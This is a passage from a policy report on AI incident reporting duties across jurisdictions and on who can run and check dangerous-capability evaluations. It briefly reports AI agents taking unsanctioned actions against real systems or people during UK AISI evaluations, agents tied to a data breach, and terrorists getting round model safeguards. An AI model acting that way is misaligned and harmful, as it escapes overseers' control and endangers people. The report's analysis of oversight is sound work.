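This is weak evidence about authorities. The chapter is mainly about organisations whose incident plans nobody has tested and whose staff have forgotten their training. It has no figures on how many organisations this applies to, and the experts did not have to agree with the points in the account. The Future Society also campaigns for stronger rules and is one of the groups behind the open letter on enforcement. But OpenAI's handling of the June alert, when staff advised against stopping the run, fits the description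 quite well.

The claim that authorities can handle reports only on paper was more accurate in 2025 than it is now, at least in Brussels. The AI Office has since sent binding requests, received answers and followed up on specific incidents. It hasn't yet publicly shown that it can reconstruct an incident without relying on the developer's account. The six countries that had no authority in November 2026 lacked this capacity even on paper.

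The Future Society makes another argument that seems better founded. It says the national AI safety institutes have the most technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while the regulators with those powers lack the expertise to use them. The United States has a similar split. NIST and the NSA have engineers but offer only voluntary practices, while California has a binding law and sends the reports to a disaster agency. The Future Society suggests formal channels between the institutes and the regulators, which would probably be quicker than waiting for every regulator to hire its own experts.

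It also recommends regular exercises, which are mandatory in aviation and nuclear safety. An authority could test itself cheaply with the triage case. Someone would submit the firm's incomplete first report late on a Friday, then record how long it took to reach the right official, whether anyone asked for the missing logs, and what the authority had decided by the seventh day. In Ireland, the exercise would also show whether the report went to the right one of the 15 bodies. Countries that already have an authority have another year to try this before a real Article 73 report can arrive.

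## Which other countries can collect usable AI incident reports?

Outside the United States and China, governments mostly deal with AI models that foreign companies built. They can't license or tax those companies, but the incidents still happen in their hospitals, banks and courts. Many of these governments have written something about AI safety, but far fewer have written rules that would get incident reports to officials.

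*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab et al., 2026) contains the most detailed count. It covers rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, the UK, Kenya and Peru. Jurisdictions were included only if they had no developer of the very largest models. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in June and July 2026, using only original texts. They recorded a rule as absent only after they had finished the search and an outside expert had checked the results. They counted a rule as a duty to report serious incidents only if it covered harm at the level of the OECD's definition, such as death, serious harm to health or a serious violation of human rights.

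### Four requirements for an enforceable duty

Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as a chain with four parts:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the harm that activates the duty
- a period, within which the report is due
- a consequence for failing to report

They argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if any of the four is missing. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has all four. Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models, does not, because it requires a report "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days.

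That seems too strict. A developer that waited a year to report a death would plainly have delayed unduly, and the AI Office could try to fine it. Without a fixed deadline, a three-week delay is harder to punish because the developer can argue that it was still investigating. The four requirements are a good way to spot weak duties, but a duty that lacks one may still be enforceable. The requirements also don't cover what a report must contain, so a country could meet all four and still learn only that a system malfunctioned.

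By this test, most of what the researchers found is weak. In the 101 documents they studied, they found 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 confirmed absences. Each provision is a section of a document, so most of the absences seem to be whole documents with nothing about reporting. The count by jurisdiction is more informative. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own, but EU law applies there directly.

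Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are Article 73 and the new Article 75(1a), under which some of the same reports go to the AI Office. The third requires Brazil's courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face corrective action. Those reports may help the Brazilian judiciary learn about its own tools, but they pass between state bodies, and no company has to send one.

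Nine provisions concern providers. Three of them, all in EU law, are binding and in force. Of the others, one is a British evaluation template that calls for firms to have reporting procedures but doesn't call for any reports. Two are in a Brazilian AI bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years and leaves the reporting deadline to sector authorities, which have not yet set one. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends notification above a threshold of seriousness but doesn't define that threshold.

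A country's general activity on AI is a poor predictor of whether it collects reports. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions but none on reporting. Three of Israel's eight provisions are about reporting.

### What the count leaves out

Schwab and colleagues studied legal texts, so they can't say whether anyone files reports or any official reads them. They recorded which bodies have enforcement powers, but not whether those bodies have the staff or money to use them. They relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and German texts, and checked it by translating back and, where needed, asking experts.

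The restriction to general-purpose AI may matter more. The study would omit a law on faulty medical devices that never mentions AI, even if that law required a hospital to report an AI tool that missed a tumour on a scan. Some of the eight jurisdictions with no duty probably receive a few AI incident reports through such laws without recognising them as AI incidents. The study also leaves out duties that apply only to near misses.

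The count also excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the most capable models. The American laws are already familiar. China is the larger gap, because the count doesn't show whether Chinese developers must report incidents to their own government, and people all over the world use some of their models, such as DeepSeek's.

### Vietnam's law and its missing portal

Vietnam, which isn't one of the twenty, is an exception to the finding that providers outside the EU have no binding duty. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and imposes a broader duty than the EU's, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news site.

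Vietnam defines a serious incident as an event during an AI system's operation that causes, "or poses a risk of causing", significant harm, including harm to life, health, human rights, property or cybersecurity. A case in which a doctor notices in time that the software missed a tumour could therefore count, though it would not under Article 73. Because the definition names cybersecurity, it also avoids the argument in Europe over whether a hacked server is damaged "property".

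Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record the incident and promptly report it. A "user" is anyone who interacts with an AI system directly, so in principle a patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot must report it. The government seems unlikely to enforce this.

A decree that took effect on 1 May sets Vietnam's deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Providers and deployers have 72 hours to send a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious ones, according to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. They must also preserve the relevant logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) notes that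 earlier drafts were stricter. The duty covers all AI systems, so it did not depend on the official list of high-risk systems. The prime minister issued that list on 30 June, effective 15 August, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

If the triage tool from the earlier example misjudged a patient in Hanoi, the hospital and the 15-person firm would both have to report. The company behind the underlying language model might also have to notify the authority because Vietnam's law, unlike Article 73, gives developers their own reporting duty. A Vietnamese official could then compare up to three accounts of the same failure, including one from the only party that can explain the model's behaviour.

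Getting that third account could be difficult. The law requires foreign providers of certain high-risk systems to set up in Vietnam or appoint a representative, but Tilleke & Gibbins say the decree doesn't make clear how this applies to services sold across borders. The law also protects providers' secrets more than EU law does. A provider of a high-risk system must keep logs and show them to the authorities when needed, but its duty to explain the system doesn't cover source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. This may not matter much for a case like the triage tool, since an investigator would learn more from the logs than from the code.

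A more basic problem was that firms had no official place to send the reports. The law requires them to use a national online portal, but on 5 June, three months after the law took effect, the portal had not launched and the government had announced no formal alternative. A hospital with an urgent incident that week still had to report it within 72 hours.

On paper, Vietnam meets at least three of the four requirements, and probably the fourth, since authorities can order a suspension or recall and the portal is supposed to publish the sanctions for violations. But the portal was missing, which a comparison of legal texts would not show.

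### Reporting through existing channels

Other countries have avoided the problem of building a portal by using reporting systems that already work. India has added AI to its reports on cyber incidents, which organisations send to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. South Korea uses its financial supervisor's incident system, and Israel uses the reports that banks and similar firms file on suspected money laundering. Schwab and colleagues describe the main rules:

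| Country | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, cyber incidents | Organisations, to CERT-In | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | None in the guidelines |
| India, online platforms | Platforms, to the appropriate authority | Material involving an offence that another law already requires them to report | None | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
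| South Korea | Financial companies, to their supervisor | An AI incident that could threaten the financial system, or the risk of one | "Immediately" | None |
| Israel | Firms covered by money-laundering rules, to the anti-money-laundering authority | Suspicion arising from generative AI or deepfakes | None fixed | None in the guidance |

South Korea has a general AI law with binding duties for developers of very large models, but neither the law nor its main decree creates a channel for incident reports. The only Korean reporting provision Schwab and colleagues found was voluntary guidance for the financial sector. When they wrote, the government was consulting on a notice that might partly fill the gap for the largest models.

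Most of these rules may work better in practice than some that look stronger, even though they look weak against the four requirements. A financial supervisor already knows its banks, talks to them regularly and has powers over them, so a bank that ignores its guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. An expert who reviewed the findings on the United Arab Emirates said the central bank's AI guidance works like binding law, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Another expert told the researchers that firms in Japan understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Firms that want to sell AI to the Japanese government also have a reason to follow its procurement rules, which include incident reporting.

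This depends on the regulator's relationship with a firm, not on the document, so it doesn't extend to firms the regulator has never dealt with. Korea's supervisor has leverage over a bank that uses a language model, but little over the foreign company that trained it.

The existing channels can also be fast. If the July breach of Hugging Face had happened to an Indian company, the company would probably have had to tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing the attack, even if it didn't know that AI agents were responsible. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the breach until 20 July. A report after six hours can't explain much, but it could have warned other companies several days earlier.

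### Harms that the old triggers miss

A reporting channel built for one kind of harm usually covers only that kind. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure with no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger no reporting duty, however serious it is. If the triage tool ranked a patient with sepsis too low in an Indian hospital, the software would have run normally and nobody would have attacked it, so there would be no reason to report it to CERT-In. The Korean financial rule would not cover discriminatory hiring tools at most employers, because they aren't financial companies. Even a Korean bank whose lending model wrongly rejected thousands of people might not have to report it, unless the failure threatened the wider financial system.

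Existing channels are much better at collecting reports of attacks and fraud than reports of bad decisions, because an AI system usually appears to work normally when it makes a bad decision.

A regulator can fix part of this problem without a new law. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told firms to file a report when their suspicion arises from generative AI or a deepfake, whether in their own dealings or in a customer's behaviour, so officials can later find and compare the AI-related reports. India took a smaller step of this kind by naming AI-assisted attacks among the events that start the six-hour reporting limit. If CERT-In's staff can't tell which reports involve AI, they can't count those cases or notice that several have the same cause.

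But an authority can only adapt a trigger within its own subject. A money-laundering authority can ask about fake voices on calls to a bank, but it can't reasonably ask about missed tumours. Its form probably also has no field for the model's version, so the report might be enough to catch a fraudster but not to explain why a bank's AI system accepted a fake identity document.

Korea's guidance goes further than EU rules in one way. It says a financial company should report if a serious AI incident *may* occur, without first deciding how likely it is. The EU's Code of Practice also mentions near misses, but the developer must first judge whether a near miss has materially undermined its case that the model is safe. The Korean approach gives a firm less room to justify not reporting, but the guidance is voluntary, so the firm can still choose not to report.

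India's approach to penalties also complicates the four requirements. Its national AI guidelines propose an incident database to which people could report without fear of punishment, and a Reserve Bank of India committee recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure by banks. The lack of penalties is deliberate. Like the safe harbours proposed for large developers, it might bring in more candid reports, but the government would have little recourse against a firm that never reports. The choice probably depends on whether the authority can learn of incidents in other ways, and a bank supervisor that inspects its banks has more ways to do so than a new AI office.

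Splitting reports between regulators, as Ireland does with its 15 authorities, also makes patterns harder to see. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining reports across models and sectors. Some financial rules on operational resilience partly address this problem by requiring firms to group related incidents and look for a common root cause. None of the AI documents in the study includes such a rule, although it would be simple to copy.

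### Why so few recorded incidents come from Africa

Judging by the three in the study, African countries have done less than most to build official reporting channels. Kenya promised a channel in its 2025 AI strategy but hasn't created it yet, and a bill that would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers is still in committee. Nigeria has a bill but no reporting duty. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and the researchers found nothing else there that they could count. Three countries can't represent a continent of more than fifty, and public databases of AI incidents are a possible source of broader evidence.

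*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that, from February 2020 to July 2026, Africa accounted for about 1.3% of cases in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and about 4.2% in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, slightly under a fifth of the world's population. Most of the African cases involved deepfakes, scams and other information-related harms.

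Several things could explain such low shares.

People in Africa may use AI less than people elsewhere. Iradukunda says that use is growing but gives no figures, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If harm and reporting were the same everywhere and Africans accounted for 4% of the world's AI use, the database with a 4.2% African share would have about as many African cases as expected, while the one with a 1.3% share would be missing about two-thirds of them. If Africans accounted for 10% of use, both databases would be missing more than half.

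There is little reason to think that each use causes less harm. Iradukunda cites research showing that models tend to behave less safely in languages with little training data, which include many African languages. AI systems can also harm people in countries where nobody uses them, for instance when criminals abroad use AI to attack an African bank.

Media coverage is a more likely cause, because the databases depend on published reports. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. Its most common sources were British and American outlets, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, so what they read could affect which incidents are included. An incident that only a local radio station covered, in Hausa or Amharic, would have had little chance of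 inclusion. According to Iradukunda, the database's editors now search African news and fact-checking sites, which should help with incidents that have been reported publicly.

Her explanation is that monitoring in Africa is "severely underdeveloped", so harms that are hard to see never become public. She thinks this may be why deepfakes and scams dominate the records, since a fake video is easier to notice than a biased decision inside a government office. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if most people in Africa encountered AI through phones and social media and few offices used it to make decisions.

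Weak institutions probably explain some of the gap, but the shares can't show how much. Both databases cover Africa over the same years, so differences in government capacity can't explain why one share is three times the other. That difference must come from how the databases define and collect cases.

Figures from other countries are even stronger evidence against treating the share as a measure of state capacity. Agarwal and Nene also looked at AIAAIC, another public collection. In May 2024, 46.9% of its incidents were labelled American, though no US state yet required frontier developers to report anything. India, with about a sixth of the world's people, had 2.3%. Schwab and colleagues later found more reporting provisions in India than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU. So a country's share can be large without any official reporting, and small while its government is building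 several reporting channels. Reports to CERT-In or a bank supervisor are mostly confidential, so even a very capable authority might add nothing to a public database.

Judging a government's capacity requires knowing whether it has a working channel, how many reports arrive through it, and what officials do with them. Nobody seems to have published this information for most African countries.

Incidents are also sometimes easier to find through sources other than the state. In July 2026, according to Iradukunda, a report revealed that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely available models to plan attacks and fix problems with weapons, and had found ways round the models' safeguards. Terrorists in other countries could use the same methods. Hardly any of the duties described so far would have revealed this misuse. The users would not have reported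 themselves, the developers may not have known who they were, and Nigeria, where the group is active, has no reporting duty. To collect reports of deliberate misuse like this, a reporting channel would need to accept information from researchers, journalists and local organisations as well as from companies.

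## Who can carry out and check the evaluations that must be reported?

After an incident, a hospital or a victim may have their own account of what happened, but the developer is usually the only source for an evaluation report. It chooses the tests, runs them on a model that few outsiders can use yet, and writes up the results. An authority that receives the report then has to decide how far to trust it.

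### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 52% on a test of laboratory work with viruses, and that it will release the model without extra safeguards. That sounds reassuring, because the model got almost half the questions wrong. A fuller report of the same invented test might give these details:

| Item | What the fuller report gives | Why it matters |
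|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final model, without its training to refuse | A model that refuses to answer scores low even if it knows the answers |
| Test set | 100 private multiple-choice questions, with one printed as a sample | The sample shows whether the test asks for facts or practical skill |
| Tools and effort | One attempt per question, no web search | A real user could search the web and try again |
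| Human baseline | Virologists averaged 40% | The model did better than the experts |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 42% to 62% | The true score could be above the threshold |
| Link to the decision | Extra safeguards at 60% | A reader can check whether the result supports the release |

Without the human baseline, a reader would probably think the model knew little about virology, even though it scored higher than the virologists.

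The uncertainty also weakens the case for release. With 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%. That range includes 60%, the score at which the developer would add safeguards. With 400 questions, the interval would be half as wide and would exclude 60%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements like these into a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, drawing on consultations with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria also cover other details, including how the developer graded the answers and how long it had to interpret the results before release. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

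STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, though a reader could then at least see that it was useless.

### How complete the reports are

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report included a sample question, a full description of how the developer had got the best performance out of the model, or an account of what result would have changed its conclusions.

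Individual tests scored much lower than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Two of the gaps were serious enough to mislead a reader. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

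OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test where each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, later ran the harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But anyone relying on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

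Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time, so these scores may not describe reports from 2026.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers AI tests in general. It uses about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

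Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had 3 of the 28 documentation items they wanted (10.7%). This figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because their tool takes many of the items from separate information cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with a thorough research paper could still score badly. Most of the results also concern ordinary abilities such as mathematics, not the dangerous ones that the new laws are about.

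For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. In the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, scores differed by more than 5% in about half. This may be the study's most useful finding for regulators. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second test often gives a different answer.

### What it takes to run a second test

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, information about it, and enough time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide model access into three levels. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words,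 and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. "White-box" access gives the evaluator full access to the internal workings.

Deeper access matters most when an evaluator concludes that a model is safe. If an evaluator asks a thousand questions and gets no dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one, or the evaluator may not have asked in the right way. An evaluator who can retrain the model has a better chance of finding out which.

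The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining it precisely, and sets a norm of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week. That is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually too short to design a new test or repeat one that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, in which case the evaluator tests a different version from the one customers get.

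Access also creates security risks. An evaluator who turns off a model's safeguards could learn how to bypass them, and grey-box access can reveal details of a model's design that competitors would want. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. Their evidence comes largely from other industries, and some of the technical tools are still awkward to use.

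The evaluator's own facilities must be secure too. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, so a new evaluator with a small budget could easily do worse.

Costs vary widely with the kind of test. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief by Dias for the Partnership on AI, gives the example of HELM, a large set of question-and-answer tests from Stanford University. Running HELM on 30 models cost about $38,000 in fees for the closed models and took 19,500 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Many regulators could afford to repeat part of that. Work with AI agents can cost far more. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI involved $400,000 of computing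 credits.

The four groups that might check a test have different strengths:

| | Access to the model | Money and staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, at any time | Their own, and plentiful | They judge their own product and want to release it |
| Government institutes | By agreement, sometimes before release | Tens of millions of dollars a year in the richest countries | Most cannot act on their results |
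| Private evaluators | By agreement with the developer | Donations, contracts and free use of models | They need the developer's goodwill |
| Ordinary regulators | Legal powers in the EU, often only the report elsewhere | Few or no model testers | They can check a report but rarely repeat a test |

With a checklist like STREAM, an official at an ordinary regulator could have noticed in an afternoon that Google DeepMind's report had no human baseline, and asked for one. The official could also check that the developer tested the version it released, but could not tell if the developer had got a score wrong.

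### Buying expertise for the AI Office

The AI Office has bought much of the expertise it needs to test models itself. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divided the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
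- "sociotechnical" risks

The sixth is for software and computing infrastructure to test AI agents. The contractors who work on particular risks will model those risks, build tests that only the Commission can use, write a reporting template, and run harder evaluations on demand.

METR has a contract to help the office assess loss-of-control risks. METR calls the contract "a small part" of its income, most of which comes from donations. A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the three-year weapons contract.

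The Commission bought expertise reasonably quickly. It published the tender on 10 July 2025, with an estimated value of €9.33 million, according to a Romanian listing, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (licitatia.ro, 2025). FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The office therefore had at least some of its contractors six months before it gained its enforcement powers. It would probably have struggled to hire permanent specialists in virology, hacking and manipulation in that time, especially since it may need some of them only occasionally.

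The sum is small, though. If all six contracts last three years and are equal in size, each is worth about €520,000 a year. The computing for one investigation like METR's would use most of that.

The office also depends on organisations that many others depend on:

- SecureBio belongs to FAR.AI's group and wrote the virology test that all three developers used. SecureBio (2026) says it had already won a similar contract from the US government.
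- SaferAI, another member of the group, won a contract worth about £64,000 to review the UK institute's methods of assessing risk. The procurement notice is Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*.
- Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and now works on its sociotechnical evaluations.
- METR receives funding from the UK institute and free use of models from developers. It has also assessed loss-of-control risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

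None of this shows that anyone has behaved badly. METR takes no money from AI companies and has a conflict-of-interest policy. A shared mistake is the more likely problem. If SecureBio's testing approach missed an important way of misusing a model, several developers, the US government and the AI Office might all miss it too, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Larger teams also buy tests. The UK institute spent £2.3 million on a fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Evaluators may become scarcer in 2028, when Illinois begins to require yearly audits.

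The AI Office was probably right to buy expertise, because it would otherwise have had much less in 2026. The tender somewhat limits its dependence on contractors, since the Commission can keep the tests and templates when the contracts end. The office still needs its own people to notice when a contractor is wrong. There are signs that it has some. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough, which AI Office staff helped write. For the most important tests, the office would do well to pay two unconnected suppliers and compare their results.

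### Evaluators with no power to act

A good evaluation changes little if nobody has to respond to it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had given almost no evaluation body the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. About four in five of the public bodies they mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI, so many of the officials who might read an evaluation report added AI to their work later.

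Separating testing from enforcement may have advantages. A developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model with an institute that can't fine it, and the institute's scientists can concentrate on accuracy. But this works only if the institute can pass its results to someone with the power to act on them. Suppose it finds a week before release that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. If no regulator can order a delay, the institute can only tell the developer and hope it responds.

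### When the tests do not fit the country

A more basic problem is that the available tests leave out many countries' languages and some of the harms that matter most to them. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. She uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result.

Most of this work is done in English, which fewer than 20% of the world's people can speak. India alone has 22 official languages. If a developer tests its model only in English and reports that it refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a regulator in Kenya learns little about how often it refuses them in Swahili.

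Adapting an evaluation for another country can take more than translation. BBQ, a common test of bias, covers nine characteristics, including race, gender and religion, but not caste. To adapt it for India, local researchers had to go through the questions by hand, add and remove some, and ask people to check that the questions made sense in context. They also had to translate them into seven languages, have translators check the results, and devise new measures before they could start testing models.

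Dias also describes a shortage of almost everything evaluators need. About 75% of the world's AI chip clusters are in the United States. Renting chips from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power. Trained people often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Data-protection rules can also make evaluations harder. One research centre in Kenya had to use complicated and expensive techniques to assess AI safety without moving personal data, although Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected privacy just as well for much less money.

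She compares initial government allocations of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with $65 million for the UK's institute in 2025. These figures may not cover the same things, so the exact ratios mean little. The interviews can't show how common each problem is. But anyone can confirm the caste example without a survey, by checking that the original test has no questions about caste.

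### Building, sharing or borrowing evaluations

Governments with little money have to decide which evaluations to do themselves. They could build their own capacity, share it with other countries, or rely on results from elsewhere.

Relying on others' evaluations makes most sense when the result would be the same everywhere. As Schwab and colleagues note, a developer can sell an identical model in every market and change only the paperwork. If British scientists find that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the model has the same ability in Peru. It would be wasteful for a hundred governments to repeat the test, and dangerous if each needed an unprotected copy of the model, which few developers would agree to provide. However, a government that relies on another's result needs a report that shows which version the scientists tested, with which safeguards and in which languages. The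 full results may also be confidential.

Other evaluations need local people. No foreign institute has much reason to find out whether a hiring tool in India discriminates by caste, and most wouldn't know what to look for. A country with its own evaluators can choose its own questions, and can still run evaluations if a foreign institute closes or that institute's government changes priorities. The evaluators would also learn skills they could use to read other people's reports and investigate incidents. The main argument against having a national institute is that a very small one may do this badly. With $2 million a year, it could not test for everything, and its best people might leave.

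Small countries can share an evaluation team that none of them could afford alone. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could share the cost of one set of safety tests in Swahili. A developer would also rather deal with one shared evaluator than with twenty national ones. In a 2024 call for proposals, the European Commission planned joint testing facilities that would advise EU members' national authorities and help them check AI systems.

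Countries that share testing will find it difficult to decide what to test first. Those that pay most will probably have the most say, and poorer countries have often had no say. Dias cites a UN survey of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes.

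The best choice therefore depends on what the government wants to know. Kenya could use other countries' results on weapons and cyberattacks, share the cost of Swahili tests with its neighbours, and ask its own doctors to try a triage tool on Kenyan cases. The triage trial needs little computing, and most of its cost is the doctors' time. Dias similarly suggests a common set of tests for every country, with local changes where needed.

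Even a government that borrows nearly everything would need a few people who can read an evaluation report critically and notice, for example, that a reassuring score came from an older version of the model or that nobody had tested the model in Swahili. They would also need an authority to take such problems to, which most evaluation bodies in Schwab and colleagues' study apparently lack.

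## What help do firms and governments get, and which gaps does it reach?

A 15-person firm that has to file its first incident report in 2028 can read official guides or send a question to the European Commission. If it applied years earlier, it can also draw on its time in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which an authority works with a company on an AI system for a limited period, normally before the system goes on sale. Authorities can send their staff on courses, and may eventually be able to ask a shared laboratory to test a product.

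All the programmes in this table have started, so it leaves out help that governments have only proposed.

| Programme | Who gets help | Who pays | Budget | What it supplies | Reporting step | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Service Desk | Anyone with a question about the Act | European Commission | No figure found | Answers, online tools | Classifying | None found |
| Spain's AI sandbox | Providers of 12 high-risk systems | Spain, through its recovery plan | About €4.3 million | Training, advice, compliance check, public guides | Classifying, filing | Outputs only |
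| Germany's sandbox pilot | Two medical-device firms | Not stated; three public bodies ran it | No figure found | Guidance, exit reports | Classifying | Lessons for authorities |
| EUSAiR, which supports national sandboxes | Authorities and AI providers | EU | €2 million | Shared procedures, trial runs | Classifying | None found |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | AI developers | EU, member states and partners | €220 million | Tests in realistic conditions | Mostly before any incident | None found |
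| UNESCO project for the Dutch regulator | Dutch and other EU authorities | EU | No figure found | Training, case studies, toolkit | Sorting, investigating | Outputs and participants' feedback |
| Pilot for Union Testing Facilities | National authorities | EU | No figure found | Test procedures, training material | Investigating | None found |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | African universities, governments and communities | Canada and the UK | No figure found | Research, training, records of harm | Detecting, comparing | None found |
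| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Civil-society groups | No funder found | No figure found | Research, community-led assessments | Detecting | None found |

### Guidance for any firm that asks

The Service Desk is the easiest help to get. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) explains that a firm can send questions through an online form to a team that works with the AI Office, and can use a "Compliance Checker" to find out whether the Act applies to it. The firm with the triage tool could therefore ask whether its product counts as high-risk, preferably long before an incident. The Commission does not appear to have published how many questions the desk answers or how quickly, and response time would matter to a firm with a 15-day deadline.

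The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 law, listed twelve sets of guidelines in preparation. One covers serious incidents and another covers monitoring products after sale. A third, on responsibilities along the AI value chain, may help small firms more than either. It could clarify what a model's developer owes to the companies that build on the model, although guidelines can't ensure that a supplier responds when those companies contact it.

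The Commission also runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for organisations that want to prepare early for the Act. It counts 3,265 member organisations and more than 36,000 views of seven webinars, which shows that many people want to understand the Act. The Pact's three core commitments are an AI governance strategy, a list of the organisation's high-risk systems, and staff who know about AI. The list would help a hospital that has lost track of which AI systems it uses, but none of the commitments requires anyone to prepare for an incident.

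### From application to diploma in Spain

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox under the Act and has published enough for readers to follow the process from start to finish. Organisations of any size could apply with a high-risk system until 23 January 2025, according to the trade publication ESMARTCITY (2025). The law firm ECIJA (2024) lists the selection criteria, which included the system's social or business impact, its maturity and explainability, the quality of the technical description, and the type of applicant.

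In April the government chose 12 systems. Those listed in the digital ministry's 2025 announcement include a tool that ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs and one that monitors transport networks for incidents. The participants included at least one large company, Airbus.

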